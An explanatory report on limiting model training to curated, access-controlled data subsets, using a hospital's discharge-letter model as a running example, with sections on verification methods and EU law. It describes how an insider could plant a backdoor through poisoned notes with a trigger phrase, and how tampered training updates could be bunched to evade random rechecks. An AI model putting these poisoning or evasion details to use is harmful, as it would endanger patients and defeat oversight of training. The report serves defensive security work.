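# Restricting model development to curated data subsets as a security control

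## What is the control, and which risks is it meant to reduce?

Restricting model development to curated data subsets is a security control for organisations that train machine-learning models on data they hold. The organisation reviews part of its data, approves that part for one project, and names the people and programs that may read or change it, rather than giving developers access to all its databases. Security bodies recommend versions of the control against three risks: a project may use data beyond its purpose, confidential information may leak, and somebody may tamper with the data to change how the model behaves.

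Suppose a hospital group holds 10 million patient notes and wants a language model to draft discharge letters. The notes are its *candidate pool*, meaning all the data it could choose from. Reviewers approve 200,000 of them, or 2%, for the project, and these form the *curated subset*. Eight named staff and one training program may read the subset, and two data stewards may change it. Those names and rights make up the *access list*.

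### How a model takes in data

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the model an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. For a language model the example is a stretch of text, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Over a dataset of n examples, the program searches for parameters θ that make the average error small:

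L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ, x₁) + ℓ(θ, x₂) + … + ℓ(θ, xₙ)]

Here ℓ(θ, xᵢ) is the error on example xᵢ. A curated subset limits a model because examples left out of the sum don't affect its parameters. A drawback is that each note that stays in counts fifty times as much in the average, since its weight is 1/200,000 in the subset and 1/10,000,000 in the full pool.

*Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*, a Google white paper by Novak, Deutscher and colleagues, describes a model as an architecture plus the statistical correlations it learns from data. It concludes that a model can comply with a policy only if its training data does.

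Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns of language from a very large collection of data, often text from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set that suits a particular task. A hospital group is unlikely to pretrain its own model. It would instead fine-tune a supplier's model on the 200,000 notes. Its curated subset would then govern only the fine-tuning, and the model would still carry whatever it had learned earlier. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that third-party models trained on web data can introduce behaviour the system's designer never intended.

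According to Novak and colleagues, pretraining also involves fewer researchers and fewer, larger datasets than fine-tuning, where researchers sometimes pick examples by hand. A short access list is therefore probably harder to keep in fine-tuning, the stage most organisations carry out themselves.

### Why training data is a security asset

A trained model learns its rules from data, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules and a colleague can read them. According to NSA and its partners, an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic of the system. A reviewer cannot easily find the damage afterwards, because the model's parameters are not human-readable. Protection against unauthorised change, which security engineers call *integrity*, therefore has to begin with the model's data.

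The other concern is *confidentiality*, or protection against unauthorised reading. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes an open guide called the AI Exchange. Its chapter *Development-time threats* explains that model developers need real data, whereas developers of conventional software can test with fake records. The hospital's most sensitive data thus ends up in the development environment, which many security programmes treat as less critical than the live system. Another chapter, *General controls*, lists training, validation and test data as assets to protect, along with the model's parameters.

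### The subset and the access list do different work

The subset limits what the model can learn, while the access list limits who can read or change the data. Either can be in place without the other. If the hospital restricts access to eight staff but lets them train on the whole pool, few people see the notes, but the model still learns from all 10 million. If every analyst in the group can open and edit the 200,000 approved notes, those files are exposed even though the model trains on nothing else.

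Limiting who can read notes on the access list reduces the number of people who can leak one, and limiting who can change them reduces the number who can plant one. OWASP draws the same distinction when it says that application engineers may need to work with the actual training data without needing to change it. The hospital applies this distinction by having nine readers and two stewards.

Two kinds of record support both halves of the control. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it. A *manifest* lists every file in the approved subset, with a cryptographic fingerprint for each. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Software still has to enforce the permissions and check the fingerprints.

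### The three risks in the hospital

"Data overuse", which is not a standard term, means using more data than a project needs or using data for a purpose nobody permitted. In the hospital, an engineer who notices that the training program can reach the whole archive might fine-tune on all 10 million notes, 9.8 million more than the reviewers approved.

The closest established ideas are two rules from data protection law. *Purpose limitation* bars an organisation from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and *data minimisation* bars it from using more personal data than the purpose requires. *Risks*, the catalogue in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), has two similar entries. *Excessive data handling* is the collection, retention, processing or sharing of user data beyond what the relevant policies allow. *Unauthorised training data* is data not authorised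 for use in that model, such as records without the right consent or unlicensed copyrighted work. Both entries apply only when data is used without permission. If the hospital's policy had allowed the engineer to use all 10 million notes and the task needed only 200,000, neither entry would apply, and only data minimisation would rule out using fifty times as many notes as necessary.

*Sensitive information disclosure* is the exposure of confidential or personal information, through stored data or through a model's outputs. If a staff member loses a laptop with a copy of the subset, up to 200,000 notes are exposed, rather than the 10 million in the pool. The model's outputs can also expose notes. For example, a user might type the opening line of a real note and get back the rest, including the patient's name and diagnosis. This can happen because of *memorisation*, a model's storing of specific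 training examples in a way that lets someone reproduce or detect them. *Membership inference* is an attack that works out whether a given record was in a dataset, which can expose confidential information without reproducing any text. If the dataset held only patients from an HIV clinic, membership alone would reveal the diagnosis. Google reserves its term "sensitive data disclosure" for leaks through querying the model, while OWASP treats theft from the development environment as a separate threat, the development-time data leak.

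A curated subset protects people unevenly here, and a comparison with *differential privacy* makes the unevenness plain. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output of a computation. A training procedure M satisfies it, in its basic form, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

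where a small ε means that the presence of one record hardly alters the odds of any result. That promise covers everyone in the dataset to the same degree. A curated subset gives the 9.8 million excluded notes something stronger, since they do not enter the training at all, and gives the 200,000 included notes no limit of this kind. Even the exclusion applies to notes and not to facts. A patient's diagnosis may stand in an excluded note and again in an approved one.

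*Data poisoning* means planting or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Google's definition also includes deleting data. OWASP distinguishes targeted poisoning from sabotage, which worsens the model's answers to ordinary inputs and is relatively easy to notice. Targeted poisoning creates a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, someone with editing rights in the hospital might add 100 notes in which an unusual phrase precedes ten times the correct dose of a drug. The model would draft normal letters and pass normal tests until the phrase appeared in its input.

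The access list directly addresses this case, because only two stewards can edit the subset after approval. It protects less against a malicious steward, or against a false note that an attacker entered in the record system a year before the reviewers selected it. Google lists both routes: data can be poisoned before it reaches the organisation's training store, or by a malicious or compromised insider.

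### Needed, permitted, trusted, good

The term "curated" can refer to several different criteria for keeping a record. The hospital's reviewers could check whether the model needs a note, whether the law and the patient permit its use, whether they can trust its origin, or whether it is well written and accurate, and a note that meets any one of these criteria can fail another.

| Reason for selection | Question for the reviewer | A note that passes this test but fails another |
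|---|---|---|
| Needed | Does the model do its task worse without it? | A psychiatric note that would improve the letters, from a patient who refused research use |
| Permitted | May the group use it for this purpose? | A cleared administrative note about parking, of no use for discharge letters |
| Trusted | Does the group know its origin and every later change? | A note from the group's own ward, fully traceable and full of dictation errors |
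| High quality | Is it accurate, complete and legible? | A polished note from a data vendor that cannot document its source |

Need is the hardest of the four to establish without using more data than necessary. OWASP advises removing fields and records that do not materially affect the model's performance, and judging this by experiment or analysis. The direct experiment is to train the model with and without the records, so the hospital may have to use data that it turns out not to need.

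Data can pass quality checks and still be untrustworthy, especially if an attacker has tampered with it. Ordinary checks look for wrong formats and impossible values, and OWASP warns that they are not sufficient against someone who designs poisoned samples to blend in. A stricter filter that discards unusual samples may also discard rare but valid ones, such as the hospital's notes on uncommon diseases, which the model may need most. A small subset can also under-represent smaller patient groups, whereas NSA and its partners ask for training data that represents all the relevant information, to reduce statistical bias.

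The recommendations conflict most sharply over the size of the dataset. OWASP and the joint guide both recommend minimising data, but they also recommend adding clean data so that good examples outnumber poisoned ones. The trade-off depends on when the attacker acts. If 100 poisoned notes are scattered through the hospital's pool, a random 2% sample would include about two of them, and the poisoned share would stay the same. If the attacker gets all 100 into the approved subset, they make up 0.05% of the training data, compared with 0.001% if the hospital had trained on everything. Dropping untrusted sources can lower both the number and the share of poisoned notes, but simply using fewer notes doesn't reliably lower the share.

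### What the published guidance recommends

The main security guides each spread this control over several entries, usually with the choice of data in one place and access in another. The most recent guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the American non-profit research institute RAND, sets out controls for each phase of a system's life. The relevant entries are in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which covers design, and in the part of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* on training. Google's list of countermeasures, *Controls*, belongs to the same framework as its catalogue of risks.

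| Guidance | Which data | Who may read or change it | Support for the claimed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | DATA MINIMIZE: remove unnecessary fields and records. ALLOWED DATA: remove data prohibited for the purpose | SEGREGATE DATA: keep sensitive data in separate areas, open only to people who work with it directly | Argument |
| RAND | Collect only valid and authorised data; build minimisation into training | Least privilege, meaning no more access than a person's work requires | A stated reason for each control, and a calculated ranking |
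| NSA and partners | Use reliable, preferably authoritative sources and track provenance | Classify data by sensitivity and set access controls to match | Argument, plus outside figures on attacks |
| Google SAIF | Use only data authorised for the intended purpose | Minimise internal access to datasets and models | A mapping of controls to risks |

OWASP gives the fullest argument for the subset. Under DATA MINIMIZE it writes that "we cannot leak what isn't there in the first place", and it extends the idea to removing records from the training set when they are deleted from the source data. No experiment is needed to show that this holds for stolen files, because a thief who takes the hospital's subset gets at most 200,000 notes. OWASP also claims that data an organisation does not collect or retain cannot be "leaked, reconstructed, or inferred from the system". The claim about inference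 is too strong. Google's catalogue has an entry, *inferred sensitive data*, for models that deduce facts about people that were not in their training data, and OWASP warns elsewhere that locations, times and activities can reveal a person's identity even after the name is removed.

The ALLOWED DATA entry gives only a definition and an objective, with no steps for carrying it out. OWASP specifically mentions personal information that an organisation collected for a different purpose and without consent to the new one, which is close to the hospital's overuse case. SEGREGATE DATA is more practical. It proposes separate areas for data engineering, training and application development, each with its own access rights. OWASP notes that a separate training area can have its own defences against poisoned data from the less protected areas.

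*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied a control. OWASP names none under these three entries, but it does under a neighbouring one, OBFUSCATE TRAINING DATA, which covers masking sensitive details that developers cannot remove. It states that risk remains while sensitive data is still present, when the masking fails, or when someone can reconstruct the data or re-identify people. The first condition applies to the hospital's 200,000 approved notes. In its entry on supply chains, OWASP adds that the remaining risk depends on the number and trustworthiness of suppliers, how thoroughly an organisation verifies provenance and protects integrity, and how fast it responds to new vulnerabilities.

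RAND ranks controls by how much risk each could reduce, using a weighted sum of the threats each control addresses, taken from the lists of OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The ranking is based on judgements about which control addresses which threat, not on tests that attacked systems with and without the control. RAND presents the order as a starting point, writes that the controls "potentially" reduce risk, and warns that an organisation's own profile may differ. Some of the judgements are open to dispute. For example, RAND lists data poisoning among the risks reduced by an entry that combines minimisation, anonymisation and pseudonymisation, but deleting names from a poisoned note does not remove the poisoned content, and deleting clean notes may raise the proportion of poisoned ones.

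The cyber agencies' joint guide focuses mainly on trusted sources, provenance, fingerprints and digital signatures. Minimisation appears only as a term in its table of lifecycle stages. The guide cites outside research which found that an attacker could gain enough control of some web-scale image datasets to poison them for about $1,000, in some cases for $60, and could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing edits just before the site's regular snapshots. These findings support avoiding unreviewed sources, but they do not show how many attacks a reviewed subset would stop.

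In its mapping of controls to risks, Google assigns its rule on authorised training data to the risks of unauthorised training data and inferred sensitive data. It assigns its access controls to poisoning, tampering with a model's source and theft of the model. It assigns neither to sensitive data disclosure, for which it lists other measures, including technologies that minimise, de-identify or restrict personal data in training, and checks on the model's output. Under this mapping, a hospital that shortened its access list would not reduce the risk of its model reproducing notes from the training data.

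The guides assert the control's benefits without measuring them. Their claims are hard to dispute for file theft and for notes left out of training, because a smaller dataset contains fewer files to steal and a model cannot memorise notes it was not trained on. The effect on poisoning and on memorisation of the remaining data depends on how a model responds to that data, which only experiments on trained models can establish. Such experiments are also needed to test OWASP's claim that AI models often tolerate reduced data better than traditional applications do, for which it gives no figures.

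## How is the restriction enforced and checked?

A curated subset limits a project only if software keeps the project's people and programs away from all other data. To do this, the hospital's staff classify the candidate pool, write a selection rule, review what the rule selects, freeze the result as a version, and store it apart from the archive. They then grant separate rights to read and to change it, run the training under its own identity, log every use, and end access when the project ends. An outsider who wants proof that the model learned from nothing else needs further methods, each of which relies on assumptions that may not hold.

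### From archive to approved version

Classification comes first because a selection rule can use only properties that somebody has recorded. The hospital labels each of its 10 million notes with its type, date, ward, sensitivity level, and the uses that the patient and the law allow. The rule might then be to draw 200,000 notes at random from the discharge notes for adult inpatients from 2022 to 2025, excluding psychiatry. If staff write the rule as a program and keep the random seed (the number that determines the draw), a second person can rerun it and get the same notes.

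Review is harder to do thoroughly. In the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) warn that people may be unable to review a large dataset with confidence after every change to it. Reading 200,000 notes at one minute each would take one person about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of work. Realistically, a program checks every note against the rule and people read a sample. A random sample of 1,000 notes would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one note in a hundred, because it would contain about ten affected notes. It would miss a fault confined to 20 of the 200,000 notes about nine times out of ten.

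The hospital then freezes the exact files that the reviewers approved. Without this step the data drifts: as Chaudhuri and colleagues observe, people clean, copy and extend datasets without giving the result a new version number. A program computes each file's fingerprint with SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The manifest might look like this, with the fingerprints shortened:

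| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Dataset | discharge-letters, version 1.0 |
| Source | Archive snapshot of 1 September 2026 |
| Selection rule | rule-07, fingerprint 51d0…9b3e |
| Permitted use | Fine-tuning a model that drafts discharge letters |
| File notes-a | 100,000 notes, fingerprint 7c1e…a904 |
| File notes-b | 100,000 notes, fingerprint e2f8…06bd |
| Starting model | Supplier's model, fingerprint b46a…d170 |
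| Approval | Signatures of both data stewards, 14 September 2026 |

The record should include the starting model because the hospital's model inherits whatever the supplier's model learned. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the British government, uses the term "machine learning bill of materials" for a wider inventory like this, covering models, datasets, parameters and training configurations.

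A fingerprint reveals changes made to a file after approval, but not a false note that was already in it. The manifest also needs a signature, because someone who can alter both the file and an unsigned manifest can replace the old fingerprint with a new one. The fingerprint must cover the content itself, not just links to it. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, an image dataset that consists of web links, where the images can change while the list of links stays the same.

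When Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote, Google had not settled how detailed the record should be. An organisation can record only a dataset's address, or it can encode every example so that someone can later check whether training used a particular one. The more detailed record takes more resources to maintain, but it would let the hospital find every version that contains the notes of a patient who withdraws consent.

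### Who may read, change and run

The approved files go into a store that holds nothing else, so that a mistake in its permissions exposes at most 200,000 notes. The access list for that store is short:

| Identity | Read | Change | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight named developers | Yes | No | 31 March 2027 |
| Training program | During a run | No | At the end of each run |
| Two data stewards | For review | One proposes a new version, the other approves it | 31 March 2027 |

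Anyone who can read a note can disclose it by copying it, because the store's permissions do not apply to the copy. The stewards must read the notes they edit, so eleven identities could expose a note rather than nine. Poisoning requires write access, but permission to add files is enough, even without permission to overwrite or delete existing ones.

The stewards' two-person rule follows Google's practice for software, in which no one can change production code without someone else's approval. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that Google introduced the practice to guard against malicious insiders and against outsiders who take over an employee's computer.

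Organisations can grant these permissions in three ways, which they often combine.

| Basis | Example in the hospital | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Members of the discharge-letter team may read | Easy to understand and audit | A broad role such as "data scientist" may cover sixty people and outlast the project |
| Attribute | Staff with current privacy training may read consented notes from the hospital network | Adjusts to the person, the note and the circumstances | Wrong labels give wrong access, and it is hard to predict who can read what |
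| Declared purpose | A program that declares "discharge letters" may read notes cleared for that purpose | Connects access to the approved use | Software can check the declaration, but not what happens to the data afterwards |

For eight people, the simplest choice is probably a project-specific role with an expiry date and a network restriction as added attributes. Declared purpose becomes more useful when several projects share a data store. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) leaves the access policy to data owners and advises organisations to limit both who gets access and which types of transaction each user may carry out.

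Its advice also covers service accounts, which are for programs instead of people. Under its own service account, the hospital's training program can read only the approved store, but under a developer's login it could read everything that developer can, perhaps including the full archive. Google is starting to sign a record that ties each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider cannot replace the model unnoticed.

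Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a stricter ideal, in which each job lists its inputs and outputs in a manifest. A sandbox, a closed environment for running the program, blocks everything else and records each file the job uses. An engineer who pointed the training program at all 10 million notes would get an error. This is difficult to set up because model training often consists of improvised steps across several systems. Some training software also lets people feed new data into a run already in progress, and specialised hardware is hard to sandbox. The organisation also has to require every team to work this way.

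Logging is less demanding for developers but only detects misuse afterwards. Software libraries can record each dataset they load, though they miss data that a developer opens by another route. Low-level storage logs record every file access, but matching those accesses to particular models is difficult. The hospital needs each log entry to include both the identity and the dataset version. OWASP suggests watching for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours. When the project ends, an administrator removes the entries on the access list, cancels any keys, and deletes the copies that the project no longer needs.

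### The copies that escape the list

Finding those copies may be the hardest part of closing a project. Developers often work in notebooks, which store code together with its output. A developer who displays twenty patient notes therefore saves them in the notebook, and may then share it with colleagues. Software also caches data locally to speed up later reads, and these copies can remain after access ends. An error log may contain the full text of the note that crashed the program.

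Other copies look less like the original. Derived features are values computed from the notes, such as a table of ages, diagnoses and lengths of stay, which may identify a patient even without a name. Synthetic data consists of notes that a model generates to resemble real ones, and it can repeat real passages. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved partway through training. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) offer a strict rule for this case in *SAFE-AI*, a report from the American research organisation MITRE: if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organisation must treat the model as sensitive too.

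A sensible default is to give every copy the same access list as its source until a reviewer decides otherwise. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend storing transformed data as a separate dataset whose provenance record links to the original, which would let the hospital find its derived tables and synthetic notes. Screenshots and files on a laptop have no such link.

Copies also give attackers a way to poison the training data. If the training program reads from a cache that other staff can edit, an attacker can change the cache while the approved files still match the manifest. The program therefore has to check the fingerprints of the data it loads immediately before training.

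### One sharing link, 38 terabytes

In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found a link that had bypassed most of these protections at Microsoft, which it describes in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Microsoft's AI research division had put the link in a public code repository so that readers could download image-recognition models from Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed code that gives access to anyone who has the link. The token's creator could have limited it to the model files, but it opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

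The token also gave full control instead of read-only access. An attacker could have replaced the models with malicious versions, in a file format that can run code when someone opens it. The link had been public since July 2020. It was due to expire in October 2021, but a Microsoft developer then extended it to 2051.

Microsoft (2023) cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it and said that the incident exposed no customer data. Its own scanner had detected the link earlier, but Microsoft had wrongly dismissed the alert as a false positive. Neither company reported that anyone had misused the access.

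The exposed files, which were not training data, leaked because they shared an account with material that the researchers meant to publish. Wiz concluded that a dedicated account for the public files could have limited the damage. Separate storage still helps when somebody gets the permissions wrong. The case also shows that an access list can look correct but be incomplete. Users create this type of token on their own computers, so Azure had no central record of it and the account still appeared private. Microsoft advises restricting each token to the necessary files and operations and setting it to expire within an hour.

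Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes two related flaws in ordinary software, with identifiers from 2023. Overly broad SAS tokens could have let attackers replace releases of Microsoft's PC Manager program. The danger came from write access, and no training data was involved.

### Proof-of-training-data

The hospital itself supplies the manifests and logs, so a regulator who relies on them has to trust the hospital. The regulator needs to know that the model learned from the approved notes and nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could easily cheat by training on an undisclosed dataset before the approved one. Repeating the entire training run to check would be expensive, and small hardware variations would still produce slightly different parameters.

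Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an approach that requires less computation. They define *proof-of-training-data* as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. In their version, the trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier makes four checks.

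1. The trainer must derive the random seed from the dataset itself, and the seed determines both the model's initial parameters and the order of the examples. The formula is s = H(H(x₁) ∘ H(x₂) ∘ … ∘ H(xₙ) ∘ r), where H is a fingerprint function, ∘ joins the codes together and r is a number the trainer picks. Changing one character in one note gives a completely different order, so a trainer cannot invent a suitable dataset afterwards.
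2. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. For an example x, the verifier subtracts the model's error on x from its average error on examples held out of training. This score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model supposedly trained on x.
3. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the parameters between neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The verifier retrains any suspicious segment and compares the result with the trainer's checkpoint.

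Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, using 18 training segments. In one experiment, they secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% computer code. The memorisation check missed both additions because a verifier cannot test examples it does not know about. The parameter changes revealed both, and retraining confirmed them. The new checks used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting the retraining.

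The paper acknowledges that the method cannot detect backdoors inserted by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. This is a serious gap for the hospital, since the 100 poisoned notes in the earlier example would be such an addition. The method also assumes that the verifier can see the confidential notes and keep them secret, that the verifier has hardware that can reproduce parts of the training, and that the trainer fixed the dataset in advance. Because the hospital is fine-tuning a supplier's model rather than starting from random parameters, the verifier also needs a trusted copy of that model. Finally, the method requires the hospital to keep the checkpoints, which are themselves sensitive.

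### Signed records and cryptographic proofs

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shifts most of the work to the trainer. An attestation program runs alongside the training and writes a signed chain of records. For every update to the model, it records a fingerprint of the data and compressed fingerprints of the parameters before and after. Extra training between two records breaks the chain, because the parameters at the end of one record no longer match those at the start of the next. If the trainer secretly uses different data within a recorded update, the program can detect this only by repeating the update, and it repeats a random 1% of updates.

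In tests, the system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. It increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters. However, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly across the run. If the program repeats each update with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k dishonest updates is

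1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, 100 unapproved notes spread over 100 updates give a 63% chance of detection. If the trainer puts them into four updates of up to 32 notes each, the chance falls to about 4%. The hospital could use a much higher p, since one pass through 200,000 notes takes only 6,250 such updates, and repeating all of them would roughly double the computation.

The verifier must have the starting model and must trust that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter the attestation program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. Their certificate also lets a verifier check whether training included a particular piece of text. A patient might welcome that, but a stranger who knew the wording of a patient's note could use it to confirm that the patient was in the dataset, so the hospital would need to restrict access to the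 certificate.

With a *zero-knowledge proof of training*, a verifier relies on mathematics instead of trusting the program. *ZKBoost* (2026) requires that an honest trainer can produce a valid proof, that a trainer can't produce one without knowing a dataset that yields the model, and that the proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond a sealed fingerprint of each. A verifier could compare the data's sealed fingerprint with one that the hospital's reviewers had signed.

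The main obstacle is computing time. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) cite a system that needed 72 seconds for one pass over about 262,000 records with logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with forms of fine-tuning that change only a small added part of the model, which would suit the hospital.

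A proof also covers only the facts in its formal statement. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving the training of language models, the statement includes the model's design, its sealed parameters, a set of evaluation texts and a score, but no training dataset. The proof can therefore confirm how well a model performs, but not what data the model was trained on. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) ties its proof to a dataset, but assumes the dataset is authentic and excludes forgery from its threat model. For the hospital, that assumption holds only if the reviewers' signatures are genuine and the verifier checks them.

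### Hardware-attested training

Specialised hardware avoids much of the overhead. A trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, is a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer certifies. A remote verifier can then confirm which program ran.

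Duddu and colleagues use this to link a model to its training data. Their training program runs in an Intel enclave with a list of permitted files. The enclave blocks files not on the list and checks the fingerprint of each trusted file when the program opens it. It then signs a statement that connects the finished model to the dataset and training settings. The hospital's manifest could serve as that list, so one mechanism would both enforce the restriction and provide evidence of it. A verifier still has to read the list, because files can also be listed as "allowed", which lets the program open them without a fingerprint check.

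This approach assumes that the enclave is secure and the manufacturer's keys are trustworthy, and it relies on an outside certifier to vouch for where the data came from. *ExclaveFL* (2024) points out that an attestation made only at the start of training can't show what happened during the run.

*Atlas* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models such as Llama 2 inside Intel enclaves with less than 10% overhead. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training large models entirely inside an enclave is often impractical, because most available enclaves run on ordinary processors and large models need graphics processors. Both can be true if the 10% overhead is measured against the same ordinary processor without an enclave. The method in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* therefore sends the heavy computation to an unprotected graphics processor and has the enclave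 recheck a random part of it, which brings back the risk of missing a small change.

### Why membership inference is weak evidence

Membership inference appeals to auditors because they can often do it without the trainer's cooperation. The auditor measures a model's error on a note and judges whether it is lower than it would be if the model had never seen the note. If it is, that suggests the note was in the training data.

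Membership inference often finds only a faint signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test one of the strongest known methods. They measured the chance that it scores a random training example above a random outside example, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, and was 0.553 for the largest, which had about 1 billion parameters. Repetition makes detection easier. When the researchers trained a smaller model with two passes over half the data, the result rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A hospital that fine-tunes a model with several passes over its data would probably make that data easier to detect.

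Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that even a stronger signal would not settle a dispute. An accuser has to show how often the test would flag an innocent developer. That requires knowing how the model would behave if it had been trained without the note, and outsiders cannot retrain a large commercial model to find out. Testing the model on notes written after its training doesn't solve this, because newer notes differ in other ways. The objection is weaker for a cooperative hospital, where an auditor could repeat a small fine-tuning run many times with and without the note.

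Membership inference tests also often flag examples that merely resemble the training data, as Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). Hospital notes follow templates, so an excluded note may closely resemble an approved one and be flagged even if the model never trained on it. An accused developer can also dispute the result, since *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can efficiently construct a plausible denial.

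Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random markers, or *canaries*, before training. The hospital could pick one code at random from 10,000 candidates and put it in an invented patient's note among the 9.8 million excluded ones, without telling the developers. After training, an auditor ranks all 10,000 codes by the model's error, lowest first. If the model never saw the planted code, the chance that the code ranks in the top k is at most k/10,000, so a first place would be strong evidence that excluded data was used in training. A poor rank is much weaker evidence that the data was left out, because the model may have seen the code without memorising it, or the engineer may have used a part of the archive that did not contain it. Planting many codes across wards and years would make large-scale use of the archive easier to detect, but a few dozen stray notes could still go unnoticed.

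## Does it stop data being used beyond its purpose?

A well-enforced subset stops a project from taking data that nobody approved. It gives much less protection when someone uses approved data for a new purpose, and none when the reviewers approved too much.

### Too much data, or the wrong purpose

The engineer who fine-tunes on the whole archive takes more data than the task needs. A finance manager could stay within the 200,000 approved notes and still use them for a purpose nobody permitted, such as predicting which patients will pay late.

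The training program's separate account stops the engineer. The access list keeps out the finance manager unless one of the eight developers agrees to help, because the store's software can check who is opening a file but not why. The hospital could allow only reviewed code to read the notes, but a reviewer would then have to recognise a late-payment model from its code.

Neither protection corrects a mistaken approval.

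| Mistake in the approval | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve 200,000 notes when 20,000 would do | Training uses 180,000 unnecessary notes | Approve 20,000 first, and add more only if the letters improve |
| They approve whole notes when the model needs only the clinical text | Names, addresses and phone numbers enter the training data | List the permitted fields as well as the files |
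| They treat consent to medical care as consent to model training | Every file matches its fingerprint, but the use may be unlawful | Check what the hospital told patients, and which legal basis applies |
| They set no end date | The notes stay available after the project has finished | Put an expiry date in the manifest |

Adding notes in steps doesn't settle how many are necessary. Suppose doubling the subset from 100,000 to 200,000 notes cuts the average number of corrections a doctor makes per letter from 5.0 to 4.9. Somebody still has to decide whether such a small gain justifies using another 100,000 notes.

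### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 5 requires personal data to be collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and bars reuse incompatible with them, a principle called purpose limitation. It also requires data minimisation, which means the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

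A new purpose can differ from the original one and still be compatible with it. Unless consent or a specific law covers the new use, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and any safeguards. Drafting discharge letters is closely related to the care for which doctors wrote the notes. Predicting late payment is much less related and could harm patients. A short access list counts as a safeguard, which is only one of the five factors. Because the notes contain health data, the hospital also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise prohibits processing such data.

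Article 5 also requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Useful evidence includes the manifest, the selection rule and the results of any experiment on how many notes the task needs.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some medical devices and some tools for decisions about jobs or public services. Article 10 requires developers to document where their training, validation and testing data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also assess whether they have enough suitable data and ensure that it sufficiently represents the people on whom the system will be used. Article 10 sets no upper limit on the amount of data. A developer who cuts a dataset too far could satisfy the GDPR's minimisation rule but fail the AI Act's requirement for representative data.

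Article 10 does not yet apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, limit Article 10 for some products if other product laws give equal protection. The hospital's model may not count as high-risk if it only drafts letters that doctors then correct.

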